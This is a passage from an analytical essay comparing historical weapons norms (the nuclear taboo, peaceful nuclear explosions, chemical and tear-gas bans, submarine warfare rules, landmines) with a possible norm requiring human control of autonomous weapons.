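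By 1991 officials were defending the taboo themselves. President George H. W. Bush had decided not to retaliate with nuclear weapons even if Iraq used chemical ones. His chief of staff, asked about small nuclear weapons, reportedly said "we just don't do things like that". Some reports at the time suggested that such weapons, used against troops in the desert, might in some circumstances have killed fewer people than a conventional campaign. But the coalition could win without them, so the Gulf War is better evidence of what officials had come to take for granted than of what they would have done in desperation.

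Some of the evidence from Vietnam also calls for caution. Robert McNamara, a former secretary of defense, insisted in 1997 that world opinion had nothing to do with American restraint and that using nuclear weapons was militarily undesirable and morally unacceptable. Tannenwald finds his claim about world opinion implausible. McNamara also had good reason by then to remember his motives as moral.

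### A taboo or a tradition

The political scientist T. V. Paul accepts that deterrence leaves much unexplained but thinks "taboo" overstates the case. *The tradition of non-use of nuclear weapons* (Paul, 2009) describes a long-standing obligation that all nuclear states have observed. According to The Strategist's *Hiroshima, Nagasaki and seventy years of nuclear non-use*, Paul argues that the effects of a nuclear attack are so horrendous that the attacker's reputation would suffer badly. Leaders foresee this and deter themselves, and over the years their restraint has become a tradition.

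The two accounts overlap, since Tannenwald also finds leaders who obeyed the norm only because of what others would think. They differ most over a leader who could escape blame, who would be free to use the weapon if he cared only about his reputation but would still refuse if he thought it wrong. Nixon looks like the leader Paul describes, restrained by reputation. McNamara looks more like Tannenwald's, since he says he privately advised two presidents never to use nuclear weapons first, although official policy threatened first use. Both kinds of restraint were probably at work, in proportions that changed with each administration. The moral kind may not come from the public, since *Atomic Aversion* reports a survey experiment in which Americans showed only a weak aversion to nuclear use.

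With nuclear weapons the difference between Paul and Tannenwald has seldom mattered in practice, because nobody can use one without the world finding out.

### Atoms for Peace

In December 1953, nine months after agreeing that the taboo had to end, Eisenhower offered at the UN General Assembly to share the peaceful benefits of nuclear technology. Through the resulting Atoms for Peace programme, the United States had made 22 cooperation agreements by 1958 and put $350,000 towards each research reactor it supplied. The Science History Institute's *Atoms for Peace* recounts that Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, foresaw energy "too cheap to meter", and that Walt Disney spoke of "our friend, the atom".

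Barletta (2001), in *Pernicious Ideas in World Politics*, treats the programme partly as an attempt to change how people thought of the atom. It coincided with a build-up of the American arsenal from about 1,200 warheads in 1952 to some 18,700 in 1960. A secret 1955 report on the psychological side of foreign policy concluded that the programme had drawn popular attention away from the image of a United States "bent on nuclear holocaust".

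So the campaign improved the country's image but does not seem to have made people more willing to see the bomb used. By Tannenwald's account, the American public had turned against the first use of nuclear weapons by 1954, the year after Eisenhower's speech, and stayed against it. Officials came to share this view over the next two decades, while power reactors spread. Nobody can know whether opposition would have been stronger without Atoms for Peace. But if comfort with reactors had carried over to weapons to any great extent, opinion should have moved toward accepting their use.

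One reason the spread of civilian nuclear power didn't erode the norm against using nuclear weapons may be that a reactor and a bomb are easy to tell apart. People who live near a power station never have to accept a nuclear explosion as part of its operation.

### Explosions for peaceful purposes

Project Plowshare began in June 1957 at the Livermore weapons laboratory in California, where the physicist Edward Teller and his colleagues proposed using nuclear explosives for civil engineering. One plan would have used 22 devices to cut a road through California's Bristol Mountains. Another would have used between 185 and 925, depending on the route, to open a canal across Central America.

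Barletta shows that Teller's laboratory promoted peaceful nuclear explosions partly to head off a ban on testing weapons. Strauss reportedly also hoped they would make world opinion more favourable to developing and testing weapons. This was a clear attempt to use civilian benefits to win acceptance for a weapon.

The United States carried out 27 Plowshare tests between December 1961 and May 1973 and spent more than $770 million. The first, in New Mexico, accidentally released radioactive steam in front of the invited press. The second, Sedan, dug the world's largest artificial crater and dropped fallout 200 miles downwind. Later tests tried to free natural gas from dense rock, but the gas came out radioactive, and by one estimate 25 years of production would have recovered at most 40 per cent of the investment. The government ended the programme in 1977. Barletta lists several causes, including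 public opposition, environmental law, the limits on fallout in the 1963 test ban treaty, the cost of the Vietnam War and the lack of any profitable application.

The Soviet programme was much larger, and public worry about health did little to restrain it. Barletta counts 116 explosions between 1965 and 1988, and other counts reach 124. In 1991 a Soviet trading firm was still offering to sell nuclear explosions for jobs such as disposing of toxic waste.

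Peaceful nuclear explosions once had international standing. Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, guaranteed countries without the bomb a share in the benefits of such explosions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that promotes and inspects civilian nuclear power, held five conferences on them in the 1970s. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device and called it peaceful. About 36 countries sent participants to the next conference, but only 25 came to the last one, in 1976, and they presented fewer papers. In 1979 the agency's governors ruled that its help with peaceful uses would not extend to nuclear explosives of any kind. Physics Today's *More on nuclear treaties* quotes a historian as saying that Article V has become "virtually a dead letter", because the US government treated every nuclear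 explosive as a weapon. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests will also prohibit peaceful explosions if it enters into force, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Peaceful Nuclear Explosions*.

The idea failed partly because nobody could verify the purpose of an explosion. Soviet officials had pointed out during the test moratorium of 1958 to 1961 that outsiders couldn't tell a peaceful explosion from a weapons test without extremely intrusive inspection. Explosions themselves were easy to detect, so governments that wanted an enforceable rule had to apply it to every explosion, whatever its purpose. Cohen's audience had drawn the line in the same place.

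The civilian label still did harm before it lost credibility. India and South Africa both used it to start what became weapons programmes. Barletta argues that the idea was useful because its ambiguity let people who wanted a bomb and people who opposed one work on the same device with different views of its purpose. This did not make nuclear attack more acceptable, but it helped more countries acquire the means to carry one out. Civilian demand for cameras and recognition software may likewise help more countries acquire autonomous weapons.

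Plowshare is also a weaker test of carry-over than its history first suggests. It never produced a harbour or a usable supply of gas, so the public had no chance to get used to nuclear explosions that made life better. Driverless cars and medical software, by contrast, are already in daily use. In one respect they are more like Plowshare than like reactors, because they let machines make choices on which lives depend. Nuclear history has no case in which a civilian version of the forbidden act worked well and became routine.

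### The taboo under pressure since 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 brought nuclear threats back into ordinary politics. Vladimir Putin put his nuclear forces on special alert within days, and Russian officials have hinted at nuclear use many times since. In November 2023 Russia withdrew its ratification of the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests, which the United States had signed but never ratified. A year later Putin approved a doctrine that widened the conditions for nuclear use. In October 2025 President Trump said he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons again. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

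None of this breaks the taboo as Tannenwald defines it, since she counts neither threats nor tests as use. Russia has fought a long war with heavy losses against a country without nuclear weapons and has not used its own. But the norm may not explain this restraint. Ukraine's supporters include the United States, Britain and France, so Russia may have held back because it feared their response. Tannenwald chose her four wars to exclude that explanation.

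The supports for the taboo have probably weakened more than the taboo itself. Tannenwald argues that arms control agreements make a decision to use the bomb harder to justify, because they add to the places where a government would have to defend it. There are now fewer of these agreements. She also saw American threats become vaguer and subtler up to 1991, when officials hinted at nuclear retaliation but privately knew they were bluffing. Russian threats since 2022 have been far more open.

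Still, a threat of this kind depends on people seeing nuclear weapons as different from other weapons, the distinction Dulles wanted to abolish. It would be more worrying if a government argued, as Eisenhower did in private, that a nuclear weapon is just another weapon. The American talk of testing hasn't gone that far. A few days after Trump's announcement, his energy secretary explained that the planned tests would involve no nuclear explosions, so the administration still thought it worth reassuring people that it would keep to the old limit.

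### How far autonomous weapons resemble nuclear ones

The biggest difference is still that nuclear tests are easier to detect than changes to a weapon's software. When a Soviet test at Chagan in January 1965 threw radioactive material into the air, the United States and Japan detected it over Japan. A software change that removes the human approval step from a loitering munition leaves no such trace.

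This makes the disagreement between Paul and Tannenwald matter much more for autonomous weapons than it did for nuclear ones. Concern for reputation restrains a government only where others can find out what it did. Nixon might well have used nuclear weapons if he could have done so unnoticed, and any government with the right software can let a machine choose a target unnoticed. A norm on autonomous weapons would therefore have to rest more on the convictions of the people who write the software and give the orders.

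The norm against letting machines decide to kill would also need many more convinced people. Only the president can order an American nuclear attack, so the views of a few men in Washington mattered a great deal in the 1960s. (Human control of that decision also has unusually broad support, and in November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed to maintain it.) Decisions about autonomous weapons fall to thousands of officers and engineers in dozens of countries. Nobody can set off a nuclear weapon gradually, but each of these people can give up a little human control without feeling that anything momentous has happened.

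The category of "peaceful" nuclear explosions failed because it rested on a claim about purpose that outsiders couldn't verify. Rules that require "meaningful human control" or "appropriate levels of human judgment" have a similar weakness, because they depend on what a commander understood and could have done at the time. A ban on attacking people with any weapon that lacks a live link to an operator would be easier to check. It would still be a poorer line than the nuclear one, because a weapon with a working link could attack without an operator's decision.

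Tannenwald suggests that the stigma on nuclear weapons had a side effect of making people less likely to question other destructive methods. In the Gulf War, she notes, American officials ruled out nuclear weapons and then explained that they could do equivalent damage without them. Coalition forces used fuel-air explosives, whose blast military officials compared to that of a small nuclear weapon, and destroyed power and water systems that civilians needed to survive. A firm ban on autonomous weapons could similarly protect decision-support systems from scrutiny. An army could correctly point out that a human had approved every strike, and few people might ask whether ninety seconds was long enough to decide.

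## Chemical weapons and civilian chemicals

Chlorine, which disinfects drinking water, was also the first lethal gas used on a large scale in war. Police use tear gas on crowds in countries whose soldiers may not use it against an enemy. Civilian chemistry is far more familiar than civilian nuclear power, yet the prohibition on chemical weapons has lasted alongside it for more than a century, despite some serious violations. Governments have also openly argued that everyday use of a substance makes its military use acceptable, an argument they rarely made about nuclear technology.

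### A ban on a weapon nobody had

At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, governments agreed not to use shells that spread asphyxiating gas, which nobody had yet developed. Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, argue that the delegates accepted the ban largely because they didn't think it mattered much. The ban applied only to wars in which every participant had signed it, which in practice meant wars among states that considered each other civilised.

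The 1899 Hague declaration against asphyxiating gases applied only to shells. When German troops first used lethal chlorine, at Ypres in April 1915, they released it from cylinders and let the wind carry it. Germany argued that gas was no crueller than blowing soldiers apart with artillery. Both sides used gas until the end of the war, and by the usual estimate it killed about 90,000 people.

Price's *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* attributes the norm's recovery from violations on that scale partly to chance. After the war, chemical companies wanted protective tariffs and the armies' gas departments wanted to avoid being shut down, so both exaggerated what gas would do in the next war, especially in Britain and the United States. This frightened people into demanding a ban, the opposite of what the companies and departments had intended. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a committee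 of experts recommended treating gas like any other weapon and forbidding only its use against cities. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a complete ban on first use anyway. Delegates accepted it easily because it seemed only to repeat what states had promised in 1899.

The Washington treaty never came into force, but diplomats reused its clause on gas in the Geneva Protocol of 1925. The Protocol forbids the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases", and the word "other" caused decades of argument.

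This history is not very encouraging for opponents of autonomous weapons. Governments gave up gas shells in 1899 because they expected to lose nothing by it, and no major military power thinks that about giving up autonomous weapons.

### Why armies held back in the Second World War

Historians usually give three reasons why the main armies didn't gas each other between 1939 and 1945. Each side threatened to retaliate, governments and the public abhorred gas, and the armed forces were not ready to use it. Price and Tannenwald accept all three but argue that the abhorrence helps to explain the other two. Armies were unprepared partly because legal and moral opposition had kept gas from becoming standard equipment. Fear of retaliation deterred both sides from using gas but not from bombing each other's cities, so they must already have regarded gas as a threshold.

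They also reject the argument that states gave up gas because it was of little use. Wind and supply problems limit its usefulness, but military staffs judged it useful on many occasions. Their best example is the Pacific war, where Japanese troops were dug into caves and tunnels. The United States didn't use gas there, although it would have been very effective and, in their view, Japan posed no threat of retaliation.

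A realist could reasonably reply that states avoided gas where it would work poorly or provoke retaliation. Price and Tannenwald themselves concede that gas was the easiest of the new offensive weapons to defend against, so it was least useful against a well-equipped army. The states that did use lethal gas chose weaker victims who could not respond in kind. An American government paper, *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), lists Italy in Ethiopia, Japan in China from 1939 to 1942, and Egypt in Yemen in the 1960s. Price would say that the attackers saw these peoples as outside the civilised world, but fear of retaliation would also explain why they chose these victims.

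Realists have a harder time explaining why the United States did not use gas in the Pacific. American leaders may have worried that using it there would end German restraint in Europe, but that reason disappeared when Germany surrendered in May 1945, three months before the fighting in the Pacific ended. The norm probably had most of its effect before the war, by keeping gas out of ordinary planning, while deterrence mattered more once the war had begun.

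### Ethiopia, Iraq and Syria

Italy had already joined the Geneva Protocol when it used gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36. Its government argued that Ethiopia was "not worthy of the rank of a civilized nation". The League of Nations imposed economic sanctions over the invasion as a whole, then lifted them in 1936. Some observers wrongly concluded that gas would be routine in the next European war.

Iraq used gas against Iran in the 1980s and admitted it only in the last year of the war. Even then its leaders said they supported the general rule against chemical weapons. "You are living on a civilized continent," the foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, said in 1988 while defending the use of gas. Price (2013), in *Taboo or Not Taboo*, describes the reaction of other governments as tepid, consistent with a long habit of tolerating gas outside the industrialised world. But after the war, and after Iraq had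 also gassed its own Kurdish population, states negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which bans making and storing chemical weapons as well as using them.

Germany denied that gas was crueller than artillery, and in 1926 the American senator David Reed complained that the Geneva Protocol would force soldiers to stab and shoot enemies whom they could otherwise blind "for an hour or so". When Italy and Iraq later used gas, neither claimed that it was humane. Price and Tannenwald treat the disappearance of this argument as a sign that the taboo had grown stronger. By that measure the norm against machines deciding to kill is still weak, since governments openly argue that autonomous weapons could spare civilians.

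In August 2013 an attack near Damascus with sarin, a nerve agent far deadlier than chlorine, killed about 1,400 people. The government and the rebels each denied responsibility. *The World's Red Line* (Price 2013) quotes President Obama's remark that "I didn't set a red line, the world set a red line". Under threat of an American attack, Syria joined the Convention and agreed to give up its chemical weapons. Critics asked why these deaths should matter more than the 100,000 others in the same war. Price, who doesn't regard gas as crueller than other weapons, replied that the gas attack had moved other countries to act when the other deaths had not. He concluded that the violation had reinforced the taboo.

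Price wrote that within months of the attack, and events over the next few years gave his conclusion less support. Syrian government forces turned to chlorine, which a country can lawfully keep for civilian purposes, and used sarin again in 2017. The United States bombed a Syrian air base that year, and attacked again with Britain and France in 2018 after further gas attacks. That same year, members of the Convention voted 82 to 24 to let its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), identify who had carried out attacks in Syria.

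That work is slow, and the team can only establish facts, not convict anyone. In January 2026 the OPCW (2026) concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped a chlorine cylinder near a hospital in Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 people it could name and affecting dozens more. The finding came more than nine years after the attack, and only after the government responsible had fallen. The new authorities gave investigators full access to the country, which the old government had never done.

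### Tear gas in Ukraine

The evidence from Ukraine mainly concerns CS, the most common police tear gas. In May 2024 the OPCW considered the accusations from both sides "insufficiently substantiated", according to The Kyiv Independent's *Watchdog*. The Moscow Times (2024) reported that in November the OPCW confirmed CS in a grenade and a soil sample from the front, the first such finding in an area of active fighting in Ukraine. Two more OPCW reports followed in 2025.

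The second of these, the OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit* (2025), shows how much work one confirmation takes. On 28 February 2025 a Ukrainian border guard near the village of Mariivka intercepted a drone's video signal. He recognised the power lines across the Dnieper River on the screen and realised that the drone was heading for his position. His commander shot at it when it was about 30 metres away. It caught fire on the ground, and the men who put it out found two gas grenades beside it. OPCW staff interviewed six people, checked the dates on photographs and phone messages, and sent material to two laboratories working independently. Both found CS or its breakdown products in the grenades, and there were faint traces on the drone's frame.

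These findings identified the substance but not who had used it. The United States went further and determined that Russia had used tear gas and chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, according to the University of Navarra's *The use of Riot Control Agents*. In *Statement of the European Union*, Attas (2026) told the OPCW's council in March 2026 that Ukraine had documented over 12,500 cases of tear gas use, and called the pattern systematic. A few months earlier, the UK government's *Statement to the 30th session of the Conference of States Parties* had put Ukraine's count of toxic chemical use at over 11,000. Both counts are Ukraine's, and the OPCW has examined only a handful of the incidents.

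Russia disputes the findings and accuses Ukrainian forces of using chloropicrin in January and April 2026 (Aleshin, 2026, *Россия ждет реакции ОЗХО на нарушения Украиной конвенции о запрещении химоружия*). In November 2026 Ukraine published a 79-page investigation blaming Russian troops for the 2024 attack that had produced the first confirmation. *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that 35 countries and the EU welcomed the investigation, while Russia's envoy claimed it rested on a fabricated social media post. The same week Russia, with 46 votes, failed for the fourth time in a row to win a seat on the OPCW's council (UNN, 2026, *росія вчетверте поспіль не потрапила до Виконавчої ради ОЗХЗ*). The EU has imposed sanctions on three bodies of the Russian armed forces.

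The rule against tear gas in war is most likely eroding among some of the soldiers who are supposed to follow it, while governments still defend it in The Hague. The norm clearly survives if the test is whether violators deny and others condemn, but the denials come from diplomats. The University of Navarra notes that in 2023 a Russian battalion commander claimed to have dropped chemical grenades on Ukrainian soldiers. An officer who says this in public probably doesn't think he is confessing to anything terrible. Ukraine's count of incidents also keeps rising despite the penalties. Nothing comparable has happened in Ukraine to the taboo on using nerve agents on the battlefield.

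### Tear gas and weed killer in Vietnam

American officials admitted using tear gas in Vietnam and said there was nothing wrong with it, an approach Russia's diplomats have mostly avoided. In March 1965 news broke that South Vietnamese forces were using gas supplied by the United States. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, defended it by producing a Pennsylvania company's commercial catalogue to show that any government could buy the gas, according to Time's *The Great Gas Flap*. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, said the gas was one "commonly adopted by the police forces of the world", as *This Day In History* records. Officials said much the same about the herbicides used to strip leaves from the jungle. A news report from that month, reposted by Realtime1960s, describes them as weed killers "such as are used in many American gardens".

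The State Department also revived Senator Reed's argument that gas can be humane. It said tear gas was for situations in which guerrillas were hiding among civilians and the alternative was artillery or bombing. Price and Tannenwald list Vietnam among the wars in which a state refrained from using chemical weapons although its enemy couldn't retaliate, which is true only if tear gas and herbicides don't count as chemical weapons.

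The argument went badly abroad. Carl Rowan, who ran the government's overseas information agency, told Rusk that "we are absolutely unsuccessful in selling something that goes under the name of gas". Rusk still refused to promise that gas wouldn't be used again, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the episode.

American use of tear gas in Vietnam met less opposition at home than abroad. Rusk had said in 1965 that he expected gas to be used only for riot control and similar situations, not in ordinary military operations. That autumn the Pentagon authorised a single operation with tear gas, saw no public outcry, and in November let the American commander use it in support of general operations. In *The Use of CS in Viet Nam*, from July 1969, the biologist Matthew Meselson pointed to a strong contrast between Rusk's assurance and the scale on which American forces were using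 CS, a tear gas. An article in The New York Review of Books from the period quotes an official who hoped that a change in public opinion about chemical warfare might let the military "use something that otherwise would be ruled out". The article also notes that the public readily accepted the sight of soldiers throwing tear gas at rioters in American cities.

This is perhaps the closest historical case to a direct test of carry-over, and it suggests that civilian familiarity did help, but with the same substances that civilians already knew. Over the same years the American government became more restrictive about lethal gas, and in November 1969 President Nixon reaffirmed that the United States would never use it first.

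### From "other gases" to Executive Order 11850

Lawyers argued over whether tear gas was one of the "other gases" banned by the Geneva Protocol. Britain and France had said in 1930 that it was. Hugh Gibson, the American delegate at those talks, objected that governments would hesitate to give up using in war a gas they used on their own people in peacetime. Buergenthal (1970), in *Legal Aspects of the Geneva Protocol of 1925*, notes that Italy, Spain and the Soviet Union were among the countries that agreed with Britain and France.

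In December 1969 the UN General Assembly declared, by 80 votes to 3 with 36 abstentions, that the Protocol covered all chemical agents used in war for their toxic effects. Most NATO members abstained or voted against. Britain then announced that CS fell outside the Protocol because it was less toxic than older tear gases. Police had fired CS in Northern Ireland the previous summer, which may have influenced Britain's position. Buergenthal calls that position untenable, since people hadn't thought the tear gases of the First World War harmful either.

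The United States had still not joined the Protocol, because opponents in the Senate had blocked it in 1926. Nixon sent it back to the Senate in 1970 with a statement that it didn't cover tear gas or herbicides. A substantial majority of the Foreign Relations Committee wanted to join but rejected that reading, according to the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *Report on the Geneva Protocol of 1925*, and the committee stopped work on the Protocol. In the State Department memorandum *The Geneva Protocol* (1971), the secretary of state had already urged Nixon to end all use of herbicides in Vietnam to win the senators over.

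The Senate finally consented in December 1974, after President Ford's administration had offered to renounce most military uses of riot control agents and herbicides. *Executive Order 11850* (Ford, 1975) put the offer into effect. The United States would not be the first to use riot control agents in war except "in defensive military modes to save lives", for instance against rioting prisoners, in rescues of downed aircrew, or where an enemy used civilians as a screen. The president had to approve any use in advance. Troops could still clear vegetation in and around their bases with herbicides, but only under the regulations for domestic use. In the herbicide rule, wording did move from civilian rules into military ones, and it made the military rule stricter.

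The Chemical Weapons Convention settled most of the dispute. It bans states from using riot control agents as "a method of warfare" but lets their police use them. The Convention doesn't define that phrase, and when the Senate approved the treaty in 1997, senators required the president to keep Ford's order in force, so the American exceptions survived.

Armies may not use tear gas on enemy soldiers in war, although police can use it on students. One reason is that troops under attack can't easily tell tear gas from something lethal, and may answer with something worse. Another is that armies have good reason to combine it with other weapons. In the Senate debate of 1926, William Borah pointed out that enemies disabled by the gas would be ready to fight the next day unless someone took them prisoner. According to a statement by Ukraine (2026), Russian drones drop gas grenades to force soldiers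 out of their shelters and into the open, where they are much easier to kill.

### A rule defined by purpose

The Convention treats any toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine or policing, and holds it in types and amounts that fit that purpose. Chlorine is legal in a tank at a waterworks but is a chemical weapon in a cylinder thrown from a helicopter. Growing civilian use doesn't weaken the rule, because the rule never prohibited civilian use. It also covers chemicals that nobody has invented yet.

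Peaceful nuclear explosions were also distinguished from weapons by their purpose, but that distinction collapsed. It has held up better for chemicals partly because a country learns how to build bombs from any nuclear explosion it sets off, whatever the stated aim, whereas nobody learns how to gas a town by treating drinking water. The setting also usually shows what a chemical is being used for, since a gas grenade dropped on a trench is not meant to control a riot.

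Checks made before any attack help support the rule. Governments have to declare the factories that make or use certain listed chemicals above set amounts, and OPCW inspectors visit some of them to see whether the records match what is there. Governments also have to declare which riot control agents they hold. These declarations and inspections make it harder to divert large quantities of nerve agent ingredients unnoticed. They do little about chlorine, which is on none of the lists because industry uses too much of it. They also depend on governments declaring honestly, which Syria did not do.

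After an attack, investigators look for physical traces. At Kafr Zeita they examined corrosion inside the cylinder, changes in its paint and the loss of zinc from its brass valve, partly to test whether someone had staged the scene. They also reviewed more than 15,600 files and 53 witness statements.

Neither kind of checking exists for autonomous weapons, and no treaty requires it. The OPCW's members created an investigating team in 2018 even though 24 governments voted against it. The CCW's members would find that hard to do because they decide by consensus.

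A rule defined by purpose could still help. It would allow recognition software to steer a delivery robot but forbid using the same software to pick human targets, so the spread of delivery robots wouldn't weaken the rule by itself. Military use is a harder problem because armies may lawfully kill enemy soldiers. A strike has the same purpose whether a person or a machine chose the target, so the rule would have to distinguish strikes by how the decision was made.

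After a strike by a loitering munition, the best record of whether a person or a machine chose the target is usually a log on the attacker's computers. States could agree to keep such logs and show them to inspectors, but the attacker would still be supplying the evidence. At Mariivka, by contrast, the grenades landed on the defenders' side, so Ukrainian investigators could collect them and the authorities could hand them to the OPCW.

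## Submarines and landmines, where restraint gave way

Most research on weapons norms concerns nuclear weapons and poison gas, where restraint has largely held. Someone who knew only those cases would probably overestimate how long such norms last. The rules on submarines and anti-personnel mines help correct for that. Many governments accepted both in writing, and some abandoned them when they were fighting a major war or feared one. Two cases are too few to show how often weapons norms fail, but both are well documented, so we can trace what went wrong.

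### A rule written for surface ships

Under the old customs of naval war, a warship could sink an enemy merchant ship only after stopping it, searching it and getting the people on board to safety. A cruiser could do this without much danger, but a submarine had to surface, and one hit from a deck gun might then stop it from diving again. It also had no room for the merchant ship's crew. In the First World War, German submarines increasingly attacked without warning. Germany's decision to sink all shipping around Britain from February 1917 helped bring the United States into the war.

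The unratified Washington treaty of 1922 contained rules for submarines as well as the clause on gas that diplomats reused in the Geneva Protocol. It would have let states try a captain who broke the submarine rules as if he were a pirate. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 kept the rules but left out the piracy clause. Submarines had to follow the same law as surface ships. A submarine could not sink a merchant ship before putting the passengers, crew and ship's papers in a place of safety, unless the ship persistently refused to stop or actively resisted a search. Lifeboats counted as safe only if the weather was good enough and land or another ship was near.

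The submarine rules were as clearly worded and widely supported as almost any weapons norm. Most of the 1930 treaty that contained them expired at the end of 1936, but that November its signatories restated the rules in a separate Protocol and invited every other country to join. Germany did so within weeks, and more than forty states had accepted the rules by 1939. Governments also defended them. When Italian submarines, unidentified at the time, attacked merchant ships in the Mediterranean during the Spanish Civil War, nine countries met at Nyon in Switzerland in 1937 and agreed to hunt down the attackers.

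### From Athenia to Pearl Harbor

Germany began the war in September 1939 with orders to obey the Protocol, mainly because Hitler still hoped to settle with Britain and didn't want to provoke neutral countries. On the first day of war with Britain, a U-boat captain sank the passenger liner Athenia without warning, apparently mistaking it for a warship, and killed more than a hundred people. The navy then loosened the rules in steps, letting captains attack ships that used their radios when stopped, then darkened ships, then armed ones. Around the end of the year Dönitz, who commanded the submarines, told his captains to "rescue no one". By August 1940 Germany had declared a zone around Britain in which its submarines could sink almost any ship on sight.

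Britain had made the rule harder to follow. It armed its merchant ships, told them to report submarines by radio, and announced on 1 October 1939 that they had orders to ram U-boats if possible. A U-boat captain who surfaced to give a warning might face gunfire, ramming or an aircraft called in by radio. Britain could reply that it armed the ships because it didn't trust Germany to keep the rule, so each side's precautions gave the other reason to doubt that restraint was safe.

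The United States had gone to war in 1917 largely over Germany's unrestricted submarine warfare. On 7 December 1941, within hours of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, its own navy ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan. The historian Joel Holwitt shows in *Execute against Japan* (2009) that naval leaders had been preparing for such a campaign for months before the attack, knowing that it would break the law. Japan was an island empire that depended on imported oil, ore and food, and American submarines sank more than 1,100 of its merchant ships. A navy that expected results on that scale had a strong reason to break the rule, regardless of what Japan did first.

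### Dönitz at Nuremberg

After the war the Allies tried Dönitz, partly for breaking the 1936 Protocol. His lawyer pointed out that the powers meeting in London in 1930 had dropped the earlier plan for criminal penalties. The lawyer inferred that they had given up on using criminal law to solve the problems of naval warfare, according to the transcript held by Harvard's Nuremberg Trials Project.

In the judgment, reproduced on the French history site PHDN, the judges declined to find Dönitz guilty over attacks on armed British merchant ships, because Britain had made those ships part of its naval warning system. But they condemned the sinking of neutral ships in the zones Germany had declared. The governments that wrote the rules had known about such zones from the previous war and made no exception for them.

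The defence also argued that a submarine's own safety must come before rescue and that aircraft had made rescue impossible. The judges accepted that this might be true but rejected the argument. They wrote that a captain who can't rescue the crew may not sink the ship and should let it "pass harmless before his periscope". Under that reading, the rule forbade most of what submarines were useful for.

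The court confirmed that the rule was law but punished nobody for breaking it. The judges sentenced Dönitz to ten years for other crimes and refused to base any of the sentence on his breaches of submarine law. They cited a British order of May 1940 to sink all ships at night in the Skagerrak, the strait between Norway and Denmark, and the written testimony of the American admiral Chester Nimitz that his country had fought an unrestricted campaign in the Pacific.

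This makes it hard to say whether the rule survived. Percy and Sandholtz include it among the norms that scholars have wrongly declared dead, and their view has some support, since the Protocol is still in force and governments didn't go on to argue that sinking merchant ships without warning was right. But no navy has since fought a submarine campaign against shipping on a similar scale, so nobody knows whether the rule would restrain one now.

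### Legro's comparison

In *Which Norms Matter?* (1997), the political scientist Jeffrey Legro used the same war to test whether stronger norms produce more restraint. He compared the submarine rules with the limits on bombing civilians and the ban on gas. He judged each norm's prewar strength by how specific it was, how long it had lasted, how well it had withstood violations, and how widely governments accepted it. The submarine rules were the strongest by these measures. The limits on bombing were the weakest, because governments had discussed them for years without agreeing on a treaty.

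In the Second World War, the submarine rules began to fail within weeks. Britain and Germany mostly avoided bombing each other's cities until the middle of 1940, and neither used gas on the other. If the strength of a rule decided how long it held, the submarine rules should have lasted longest and the limits on bombing should have failed first.

Legro explains this pattern by military culture, meaning an armed service's settled beliefs about how to fight a war. He identified these beliefs from prewar doctrine, planning and training, so he wasn't just inferring them from what each service later did. The German submarine arm had prepared to attack trade. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Trial of Admiral Doenitz* records that Dönitz readily admitted this at his trial but insisted he had trained his crews to do it within the rules. He also had unusual freedom, since the naval command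 decided only how many submarines to send to each area, according to the verdict as given on TracesOfWar. The British navy believed in battleships, saw submarines as minor helpers, and kept to the rules for longer.

The two countries reversed roles in the air. The Royal Air Force had built its identity on bombing the enemy's homeland, while the German air force had trained mainly to support the army. In May 1940, Britain was the first to bomb industry in the other's cities. Germany began its sustained bombing of London that September. Neither country's army thought gas was much use as a weapon.

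Legro's argument is open to good objections. Germany had already bombed Warsaw and Rotterdam, so its restraint applied only to Britain. British submarines gave up little by sparing German merchant ships, because the surface fleet had already driven most of them off the oceans. And if Price and Tannenwald are right that opposition to gas left armies unprepared to use it, the norm had partly produced the culture that Legro treats as a competing explanation.

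The American order of December 1941 also fits poorly with Legro's emphasis on military culture. The US Navy built its plans around battleships and had trained its submarine crews mainly to attack warships, yet it abandoned the rule on its first day at war. Culture is probably a better guide to which service will push to break a rule first than to what a country does once it is fighting for high stakes.

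Still, Legro's central finding is hard to dismiss, because the best-drafted of the three rules failed first. It suggests that, for autonomous weapons, the number of governments endorsing human control matters less than what each armed force teaches its officers to value. An artillery branch that prizes the commander's personal responsibility for every shell has more reasons of its own to keep a human decision than a drone unit whose reputation depends on how many targets it hits each week.

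### Mines as an early form of delegation

An anti-personnel mine is a simple way of leaving the decision to kill to a device. A soldier buries it, arms it and walks away. When somebody steps on the plate, their weight sets off the charge. The soldier doesn't know who that will be, or whether it will happen in an hour or in thirty years.

Whether a mine counts as an autonomous weapon depends on how strictly "selects" is defined. Unlike a loitering munition, a mine has no stored target profile. Roughly speaking, it responds only to enough weight pressing on it, and a child can be heavy enough. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons excludes mines. Morally, mines and autonomous weapons have a lot in common, since a person sets the conditions and the victim's own movements set off the weapon.

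The Ottawa Convention, which banned anti-personnel mines in 1997, defines them as mines designed to explode through "the presence, proximity or contact of a person". Soldiers can therefore lawfully use a Claymore, a charge that sprays steel balls in one direction, if one of them watches the path and fires it by hand, but not if a tripwire sets it off. The explosion and the wounds are the same in both cases, but the tripwire removes the human decision to fire. Most governments have thus already accepted, for one class of weapon, something close to the strong claim that no device may kill a person without a human decision about that attack.

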